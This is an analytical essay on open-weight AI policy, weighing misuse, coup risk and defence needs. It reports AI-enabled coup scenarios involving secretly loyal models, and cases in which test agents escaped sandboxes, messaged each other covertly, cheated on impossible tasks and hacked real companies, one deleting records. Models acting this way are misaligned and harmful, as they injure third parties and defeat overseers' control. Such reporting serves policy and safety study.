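If AI stops improving, he argues, the rules will have been unnecessary and somewhat bad for competition, which people can live with. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks the rules will have left a few companies in control of it.

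This is a good argument against anyone who wants restriction because they expect the second future. It would be odd to believe that a model could help someone kill millions but could never help anyone seize a country. But the two abilities might not arrive together. A model could help a trained team with a pathogen years before any AI could replace an army, and misuse would then be the greater danger for a time.

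Howard's argument is in tension with his claim that controls on AI are futile because weights are easy to steal and volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers. If he is right about that, the rules would not keep the technology in a few hands for long. He could reply that criminals and governments would get copies while law-abiding people went without. That would be bad, but having many rival holders of the best AI is a different danger from domination by one of them.

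Events since 2023 have also weakened Howard's explanation of where concentration comes from. He put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million, which thousands of large companies could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost in the billions. The cost has made frontier development more exclusive without the licensing scheme Howard feared.

### How a small group could seize power

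In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a company with a better model would take over a country, which Howard does not do in any detail. They start from the point that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to turn up. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a leader can do. AI that could replace them would remove that limit, and the paper describes three ways this could help someone stage a coup.

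**Open loyalty to a leader.** Suppose an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and some of the robots follow it. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

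In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces its human researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model makes its successors secretly loyal to him too. Years later the army buys a descendant of these models, which passes every test and then sides with him in a coup.

In the exclusive-access scenario, a few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. They might use it to hack into the army's robots or to build a force of their own. They might also use more conventional methods, such as propaganda and legal loopholes, with far better advice than their opponents have.

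The last of these matters most for the dispute over open weights because it results partly from fear of misuse. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge them to keep AI away from terrorists and rival states. It also expects access to narrow inside each company. For safety reasons, companies will withhold their most dangerous capabilities even from many employees, while executives demand exceptions for themselves. Once AI does the research, fewer employees will need access.

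A government that came to power this way might be very hard to remove. Strikes would achieve little against a ruler who could replace the strikers, and the ruler could eventually replace his allies too. If the coup happened in the country with the best AI, its leaders might then dominate other countries, which would be a catastrophe on the same scale as one caused by misuse.

The evidence that it will happen is thin. All three routes need AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the paper, and the loyalty routes also need governments or armies to deploy it widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought describes such deception as basic and easy to discover. It judges the risk "alarmingly high" by reasoning about how the parts would fit together. But the case for catastrophic misuse rested on similar reasoning in 2023, and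 anyone who took that case seriously before there were strong tests should not dismiss this risk because it lacks them.

Forethought's summary list of recommendations does not include publishing weights. Forethought accepts that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. But some capabilities, such as weapons research, are too dangerous for that, so it wants several independent groups to oversee them. It would give auditors, legislators from all the major parties and government safety institutes access to many other capabilities. It would prefer to make strategic advice available to everyone, which a company could do through an ordinary service.

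Some of its remedies would be harder to apply to open models. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups. It also wants developers to keep logs of how people use the models, and to sell models to governments under contracts that the government cannot change alone. A general with a downloaded model could train away its refusals on the army's own computers. The developer would not see the usage logs and would have no contract with the army.

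### Whether published weights disperse power

Publishing weights does spread some power, as supporters of release usually assume, but how much depends partly on who has the chips to run the models.

Suppose a company with a million chips and a university with a thousand of the same chips have identical weights. The company can run a thousand times as many copies. This hardly matters if both want a chatbot for their staff, but it matters a great deal if the task is to search every military system for flaws at once or do ten years of weapons research in a month. Forethought warns that even when everyone has the model, exclusive access can persist if the computing power needed to get the best results from it is concentrated. Howard's own picture of a new feudalism has "an elite few" owning the computing power, and publishing weights would not take it away from them.

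Open weights do more to reduce dependence. Running a model costs much less than training one, so many companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. If the work were comparable, closed models would earn about twelve times as much per unit (0.96/0.67 against 0.04/0.33). It probably isn't, since people may use closed models for harder tasks, and some people run open models on their own machines and pay nobody. Mozilla also favours open technology. But even a much smaller gap would suggest that open models save their users a lot of money.

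The strongest models may also never be published. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model. A six-month lead is unlikely to be enough to take over a country while AI improves at an ordinary pace. But it could become an enormous gap if AI begins to do most of the research on its own successors, which is when Forethought thinks a coup is most plausible. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also expects most of the important things to keep happening with closed models. It describes AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions as a greater worry than open models spreading across the internet.

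Open weights also leave the decision to publish with the few organisations that can train strong models. Any of them can stop publishing, as Meta has suggested it might do with its best models. People keep the copies they have, but these copies become less useful as a check on power each time a stronger model appears.

Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to build it on open protocols. The comparison is more encouraging about innovation than about power. Although anyone could use the protocols, only a few companies could afford the data centres, and they came to dominate search and cloud computing.

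Amodei replies that publishing weights is irrelevant to the danger from an authoritarian state. He is right about a state that can train its own model, since publishing other models would not take that one away. But by the same reasoning, an American company or government with a secret model would also be dangerous whatever other people published. Amodei's reply gives no reason to worry less about that danger, and shows only that a remedy has to reach the secret model. A rule forcing developers to publish their strongest weights immediately would do so, but it would also give everyone the most dangerous models, and the main supporters of release do not ask for it.

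The best argument that open weights help against domination is that they make it harder for a government to cut people off from AI. In June 2026, a single government order took a model away from all its users within hours. The government had a security reason and later restored access. A government seizing power could give a similar order against journalists, courts or opposition parties just when they most needed good advice and help defending their computers. It could not switch off copies already running in thousands of places, many of them abroad. This advantage remains even if the open model is somewhat behind the frontier, but it is smaller for very large models, because a government can find and seize big clusters of chips more easily than laptops.

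But the same weights would be available to people trying to seize power, including those who could not have trained a model or persuaded a company to help. Whether they or the defenders gained more would depend on who had the chips, the soldiers and the time to prepare, and nobody has good evidence on that. Open weights are therefore a fairly reliable remedy for dependence, but it is unclear whether they would help prevent domination.

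Withholding weights probably makes domination somewhat more likely, as the symmetry objection requires, especially if the restriction is permanent and covers models close to the frontier. But the cost of training, the ownership of chips and the secrecy of internal models would concentrate power under either policy. Critics of either policy can therefore count only the risk it adds, which is extra concentration of power for withholding and extra misuse for release.

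### Other ways to limit concentration

If open weights were the only protection against domination, even an uncertain one might be worth its risks. They are not. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the idea that people have to choose between powerful open models without adequate oversight and power concentrated in a few laboratories. Several other measures bear more directly on who holds power:

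| Measure | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Stop mergers and exclusive deals that shut out rival developers | Cases are slow, and high training costs favour large companies anyway |
| Public computing | Let independent researchers work near the frontier without joining a laboratory | It is expensive, and whoever runs the machines gains power too |
| Audits | Find secret loyalties and capabilities that a company has hidden | Auditors need deep access and skills close to the company's own |
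| Limits on government use | Prevent any one person from commanding enough AI for a coup | A determined leader may ignore or repeal them |
| Structured access for overseers | Give legislators and auditors the same capabilities as executives | The company or government can withdraw it |

Competition law is meant to prevent dependence on a single supplier. It can keep several suppliers in business, which also makes it harder for any one of them to pull far ahead. But having several suppliers would not protect anyone from a head of state with authority over all of them.

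Konwinski prefers a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could share frontier-scale computing power. He says the answer is not "openness at all costs". He accepts that the commons' budget would never match those of the largest laboratories. It could still train people who understand frontier AI and do not work for the companies that make it, and an auditor or a legislature would need such people.

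Audits deal with secret loyalty better than published weights would. In an experiment that Forethought describes, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Most open releases leave out the training data, so someone who downloads the weights can study the model's internal workings but may lack the most useful evidence. An auditor with legal powers could demand both the weights and the training data from a closed company.

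Limits on government use address the danger most directly. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies should buy from several independent developers, and that AI systems in government should not serve a party's interests. The Fable 5 case suggests also requiring a government that cuts off a model to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal. Courts already provide some protection. In March 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway reports that a federal judge paused the designation, although an appeals court had refused to intervene in a parallel case.

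A leader who has decided to seize power may ignore the courts. Forethought answers that modest obstacles could prevent most attempts, because many people who would take power if it were easy will not plan for years to get it. That is plausible, but it is a guess about people who have not yet had the chance. Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that downloaded copies already exist and need no government's cooperation, while many of these protections are still proposals. The case for withholding the strongest models' weights would be more convincing if its advocates put as much effort into getting these protections adopted as into restricting weights.

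### Commercial interests

Some people think the talk of danger is a cover for business interests. On 22 November 2026 Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it published its Llama models, accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". According to NDTV, he said that Amodei had done this since GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld in 2019, and that Amodei wanted to stay in control himself. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing to control religious doctrine. The comparison simplifies the history, since printers in Aleppo were producing Arabic books in 1706 and historians question some accounts of the earlier bans.

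Amodei's public record does not fit the charge very well. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. He rejected a ban in a July 2026 post. These statements do not settle what he wants, since someone who wanted a ban might still avoid calling for one, but LeCun has not shown that he knows what Amodei wants either.

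Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, since a good free model limits what it can charge, but supporters of open weights have interests too. Nvidia, which organised the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, sells chips to the companies that run open models, and a cheaper model leaves those customers with more money for hardware. Companies that build products on other people's models would rather get those models free. A developer behind the frontier may publish its weights because it could not charge much for them anyway.

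Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust claims that only the company can check, such as Anthropic's count of the attacks it has prevented or an open developer's assurance that its model is harmless. It doesn't justify rejecting an argument that anyone can check. Davidson and his co-authors' account of a coup would be equally sound or unsound if Nvidia had paid for it, and people can strip the safeguards from an open model whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so.

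## What defenders and safety researchers lose without weights

Whether open weights would help stop a coup is mostly guesswork, but security staff and safety researchers already rely on them for work that could make everyone safer. Security staff use open models to examine material that closed models refuse to handle, and safety researchers study their internals to learn how they work. Both groups would lose something if developers stopped publishing strong models, though how much would depend on whether closed developers could meet their needs in another way.

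### An investigation that closed models refused

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted AI agents to go through the log, rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate the damage from the decoys.

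The team first tried frontier models through commercial services. The job required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". So the team ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the job took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack code and the credentials in the log inside the company.

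Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that it had set Fable's filters to block some requests "that we know are likely benign", according to the technology news site The Stack.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. That is alarming in a model anyone can download, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face, because attack code looks the same whether a criminal or an investigator submits it.

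This case shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence at a very bad moment, and that an open model somewhat behind the frontier was good enough to reconstruct this attack. One case cannot show how often this happens. No closed model did the reconstruction, so nobody knows whether one would have done it better. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has plenty of hardware and engineers who routinely work with large models. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller company could do the same without an expensive server, and another replied that four small machines would be enough and would not cost a fortune.

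People drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built around such models, and he had already publicly opposed restricting them.

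Sacks is right that a filter protects people less if a similar model without one is free to download. But the best closed models were better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so removing their filters for everyone would still have helped attackers. Hugging Face itself advised only that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

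### Whether trusted access would have been enough

A closed developer can also give security staff structured access by verifying their identity and relaxing its safeguards for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this before the attack. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI began in February and was expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted customers could use a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, therefore went too far in her view, reported in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, that no frontier provider had a verified path for incident responders.

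Anthropic's programme would probably not have helped much that week unless Hugging Face had already joined. Under the mid-July terms in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the programme did not cover Fable. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, but the investigation took only hours. Approval could be faster, and the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that one researcher was approved within three hours of applying.

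Approval lifted the blocks on work with both offensive and defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but not on activities that are almost always malicious, such as stealing data in bulk. The log of a serious attack may contain both kinds of activity. Anthropic also required approved customers to let it retain their data, so Hugging Face could not have kept the log entirely to itself.

Anthropic has since improved the programme. In October, the *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access, with a target of seven business days for a decision. By December, the lowest level explicitly covered incident response and malware analysis, individuals could apply for it, and the target was two days. Anthropic still warns that approved users may run into some refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the attack, but Hugging Face had already started its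 reconstruction with open models when the two companies' teams got in touch, according to OpenAI (2026).

A security team that enrolled today, before anything went wrong, could therefore get most of what Hugging Face needed. Some teams would still miss out, because Anthropic's October terms allow it to refuse any organisation whose identity it cannot confirm, that could be forced to hand over its access, or that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions, but a hospital under an authoritarian government may be refused because of where it is, even though it needs protection from hackers as much as a hospital in Ohio does. Anthropic can also withdraw access at any time.

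An open model avoids these problems, and it does not have to be the best in the world for work like reading logs. GLM-5.2 is already in circulation, so a rule about future releases would not take it away from anyone. Such a rule would start to hurt defenders once attackers had tools that the available open models could no longer counter, which might not take long. A strict capability threshold adopted at the start of 2026 might also have prevented GLM-5.2's release, since it was only a few months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks.

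### Attack and defence in software

Supporters of release often go further and claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Astral Codex Ten gives their slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The slogan is most convincing for models that criminals can already download and less so for unreleased ones, because withholding the weights may keep those from most criminals for a while. Whether releasing such a model would help defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack.

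Software is the best case for the claim. The maker of a program has the source code, can search it for flaws before anyone else does, and can send one fix to every customer. By OpenAI's own count, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April 2026. That count does not measure how many attacks the fixes prevented, but finding and fixing flaws on that scale is useful.

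The main difficulty is that a fix protects only the people who install it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that many defenders of water, electricity and local government systems have small budgets, few staff and ageing equipment. Their systems may stay vulnerable long after a fix exists, and AI is getting better at exploiting known flaws.

ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers published in May 2026, measures this ability. It gives a model a known flaw in real software and asks for a working attack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other system tested succeeded on fewer than 15. The top three models were all closed, and publishing the weights of either of the top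 two would have made most attackers much more capable.

Speed matters because customers take time to install fixes. Suppose a company publishes a fix, 90% of its customers install it within ten days, and the rest take a year. If attackers need two weeks to turn the published fix into a working attack, they can reach only the slow 10%. If a new model lets them do it in one day, they can also reach most of the other customers before they update. The same model might have helped the company find the flaw sooner, but that would not protect customers who had yet to install the fix.

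Vetted access can give defenders a head start, because the software's maker can use a strong model for weeks or months before most attackers have anything similar. An open release gives both sides the model on the same day. The evidence from software is therefore a good argument for getting strong models to as many defenders as possible, but a weaker one for publishing the weights.

Willison replies that limits on closed models may be making people less safe, since capable Chinese open models seem to have no such limits and anyone could probably train away any they do have. Vetted access is also slow to reach everyone. OpenAI reported in September that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its access programme, and promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. That is a serious effort, but far more than 2,000 organisations have computers to defend.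 The case for publishing weights grows stronger the longer most of them have to wait and the better the open models that attackers can already download.

### Attack and defence in biology

Defence may be slower in biology than in software, where a company can send a fix to every customer overnight. Amodei worries in his post for Anthropic that a biological attack could be quick and use materials that are easy to get, while defence would take years. His example of the best case for defenders is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but making billions of doses and giving them to people one at a time took much longer.

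Amodei's case is an argument rather than a finding, and its weakest part is the claim that an attack could be quick. In the trial of novices, most participants with unfiltered AI failed at the core laboratory tasks. The trial does not refute him, though, because he is talking about more capable models.

A better reply is that defenders can act before an outbreak, because companies that make DNA to order can screen both orders and customers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in his 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs. He does not think it would be enough once AI can substantially help with research into new biological weapons. He also expects that defences could eventually remove the danger altogether, perhaps with the help of much more capable AI.

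But none of this is much of an argument for open weights. DNA companies can screen their orders whether or not anyone publishes a model. Vaccine researchers could use a strong model through structured access, and they would still have to run trials and build factories. Wide access would probably help defenders less in biology than in software, while the worst attack could be much deadlier. The same frontier model may be good at both subjects, so publishing its weights to help software security would also give everyone dangerous biological knowledge, unless the developer can keep that knowledge out of the model.

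### Which research needs the weights

Safety researchers have a different complaint about closed models, which is that they often cannot see or change what is inside. A lot of useful work needs no such access. A researcher can find out whether a model lies, refuses or makes things up by asking it questions. Other projects need more:

| Research | What the researcher needs | Whether structured access could provide it |
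|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model behaves | Ordinary use of the model | Yes |
| Studying its internal representations | The signals that pass through the network as it works | Yes, if the developer gives unusually deep access |
| Testing whether safeguards survive modification | Freedom to retrain the model, including for harmful purposes | Yes, if the developer agrees to it |
| Reproducing an earlier result | Exactly the same model | Only while the developer keeps that version available |
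| Tracing behaviour to the training data | The data and training code | Yes, if the developer shares them; weights alone are not enough |

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, looked at how scientists use open and closed models. Most of the studies that retrained a model or examined its internals in detail needed the weights. Researchers who used closed models almost always just prompted them, but this reflects the access developers were offering, and they could offer more.

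*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how developers could give outside evaluators what it calls white-box access, which would let them see a model's internal signals and retrain the model in ways of their own choosing without taking a copy. This would cover most of the work in the table. However, someone who can see the internal signals may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights, so developers would have to add technical, legal and physical protections. They are unlikely to offer such access to every graduate student who requests it.

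Whoever gives out access also has to guess who will do something useful with it. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer who picks researchers from a few priority fields may overlook contributions nobody foresaw. Tse and colleagues connect open weights to accountability, because people can check a developer's claims without being chosen by that developer. Even a company that doesn't knowingly choose friendly researchers would have little reason to look for hostile ones.

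Reproducing results is the hardest thing to do through a hosted service. A downloaded file stays the same, but a developer can change or retire a hosted model, and a government can have it switched off, as happened to Fable 5 for 19 days. Even so, Tse and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a model's training from the weights alone. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford University says researchers also need the training data, for example to study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions. For such questions, an open-weight model is not much better than a closed one.

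### How strong the model has to be

A rule that withheld only frontier models would still leave researchers with all weaker models, so their loss depends on how often they need the strongest ones. Three projects from 2025 suggest different answers about how often they do.

Goodfire, an American company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined DeepSeek's R1, an open model then close to the frontier. It found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to steps in the model's reasoning, such as reconsidering an answer. Someone who only wanted to develop the technique could have used one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and published, but Goodfire needed R1's weights to learn about R1 itself.

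Before OpenAI published GPT-OSS, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such tests as necessary for judging the worst an open model could do. Testing a weaker model would not have shown what GPT-OSS could do. But the tests did not require published weights, since OpenAI ran them before release and outsiders could have repeated them through white-box access.

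O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of training data and trained their own models, so they didn't need a frontier model or anyone else's weights. Their models were small enough for a research group to afford. Only testing whether the method works at the frontier would require a much larger model.

Most safety research can probably be done on weaker models and still benefit stronger ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on safeguards, says that developers of closed models often adopt techniques first developed on open ones. The exception is research on behaviour that appears only in very capable models. For example, if a model is good at detecting when it is being tested, a researcher may learn little about that ability from an older model that lacks it. For this work, outsiders need either strong open models or much deeper access to closed ones than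 they usually get.

Publishing weights also does not guarantee that anyone will do the research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems and finds that there is still little work on safety tools made for open models.

### An attempt to weigh deaths against research

In an unusual 2025 post, Greenblatt estimated how many deaths open weights might cause and still narrowly favored release. The post concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and Greenblatt thought other companies' models already had this ability or soon would.

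He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year, on average across possible futures. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of an enormous disaster. He compares this with a world where no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

Greenblatt puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million and thinks open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). To reach his total of 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid-19. He thinks that the worst events account for much of the risk and that one attack might inspire others, but he does not show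 how he gets from these figures to the total. He calls the estimate very uncertain and says that, as far as he knows, it is similar to what relevant experts think.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. If there were nothing else to consider, he would call the releases harmful.

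He thinks the overall danger from AI is much larger than the danger from misuse of open weights. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through takeovers and in other ways. Open weights could reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from misuse.

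Greenblatt does not calculate how large the benefit would have to be, but his figures are enough to do so. 20% of the 8 billion people alive is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open releases would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that total by more than one part in 16,000 (100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion). Even if misuse killed a million people a year, the threshold would be only one part in 1,600. For someone who expected AI to kill only 0.2% of humanity, the threshold at his original 100,000 deaths would be one part in 160.

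This makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even be sure that open releases reduce the danger. Greenblatt himself says that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks would probably be bad. If open releases raised the danger by one part in 16,000 instead of lowering it, they would cause about 200,000 deaths a year, twice as many as misuse alone.

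Greenblatt assumes that outside researchers would make good use of strong open models. One commenter on the post disagreed, saying safety researchers had barely touched the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly used versions with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the largest ones closed and preserve most of the benefit. Another commenter replied that people do use a 70-billion-parameter model and would move on to bigger ones. Greenblatt also says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, so a company that wants to keep its weights private could weaken his argument considerably by providing that access.

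His estimate of how many deaths open weights would add depends on closed models being well protected. If amateurs can get the same help by jailbreaking a closed model, the true number is lower.

Greenblatt's recommendations are more cautious than his conclusion suggests. He would not campaign for these releases, because they would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he thinks a company that went ahead on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against the releases either. He wants developers to keep the safety promises they have made, filter virology out of the training data of such models, and push for better DNA screening.

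The post contains no later revision of the estimate, and the novice trial, which used models from the same summer, is too imprecise to confirm or refute it. Greenblatt thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He was less sure about models that could significantly speed up bioweapons research, but thought releasing them would probably be bad too. Anthropic was much less sure about whether Mythos 5 could do this than about its earlier models, so someone who accepted Greenblatt's argument in 2025 could consistently oppose an open release of a model that strong.

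## Accidents and breaches at closed laboratories

A developer that withholds a dangerous model still has it. Its staff test the model, often with the safeguards switched off, and may use it in their own work for months before anyone outside can. Some supporters of open weights therefore deny that a closed model is a safe baseline for judging a release.

The programmer antirez, who created the database software Redis, replied to Amodei's post in July 2026. He thinks AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, either while the company is testing a new model or because one of the few people with access misjudges how powerful it is. He adds that one malicious employee could leak a closed model's weights.

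danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, also puts the main danger inside the frontier companies, but for a different reason. This post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, and its author works for a company that serves open-weight models. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. danielms thinks current open models are not capable enough to start this, and that only frontier companies have the computing power for it.

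That is a forecast about future systems. antirez's claim is easier to test, because closed laboratories had several accidents in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them score well. Between 11 and 13 July they took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

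METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

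OpenAI had several warnings. According to the company's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI shut it down, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

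Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in itself, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible or whether the model was open or closed. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. It received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

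OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake by Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left them connected.

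According to Anthropic's first account, the most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

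The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review in late July, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. It could presumably have found the first ones in April if it had looked.

The first review also missed a case. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

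Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It was most worried about Mythos 5, which hardly changed its behavior when given clearer signs that the internet was real, until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Anthropic also reported in the later account that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

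Meta had a similar accident with its closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a test. MacCarthy reports that the test environment was again Irregular's and again misconfigured, so two competing developers had the same weak point. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after it started selling access to the model, but MacCarthy does not say when Meta found out.

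On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In this case the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

### What the developers could still switch off

The companies were able to stop some of this activity. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it, and had locked up the weights. Its control was still incomplete, because on 29 July it found another version from the same family running.

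OpenAI also paused some of its training more widely for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It later required its strictest security for work involving Astra, its next model, and said many of those projects would stay paused until they met the new standard.

Anthropic followed. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a narrower account, saying that the company paused the higher-risk parts of one kind of training, hacking tests run by outside parties and, briefly, its own hacking tests.

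These pauses were short and voluntary, and neither company describes withdrawing a public product over the incidents. But a closed developer can withdraw one, as Anthropic did in June when the government ordered it to take Fable 5 offline.

Anthropic can also replace a model that turns out to be reckless. It built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can prove, and 30% is still bad, but it can move its customers to a better model. It could not do that if it had published the weights of Mythos 5.

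### Whether the accidents favour release

antirez is probably right that a laboratory is where the first serious accident will happen. The strongest models exist there first, and the companies run them many thousands of times on tasks that reward persistence and trickery. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point, that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so open-weight hobbyists would not be ruining a situation that the big companies had under control.

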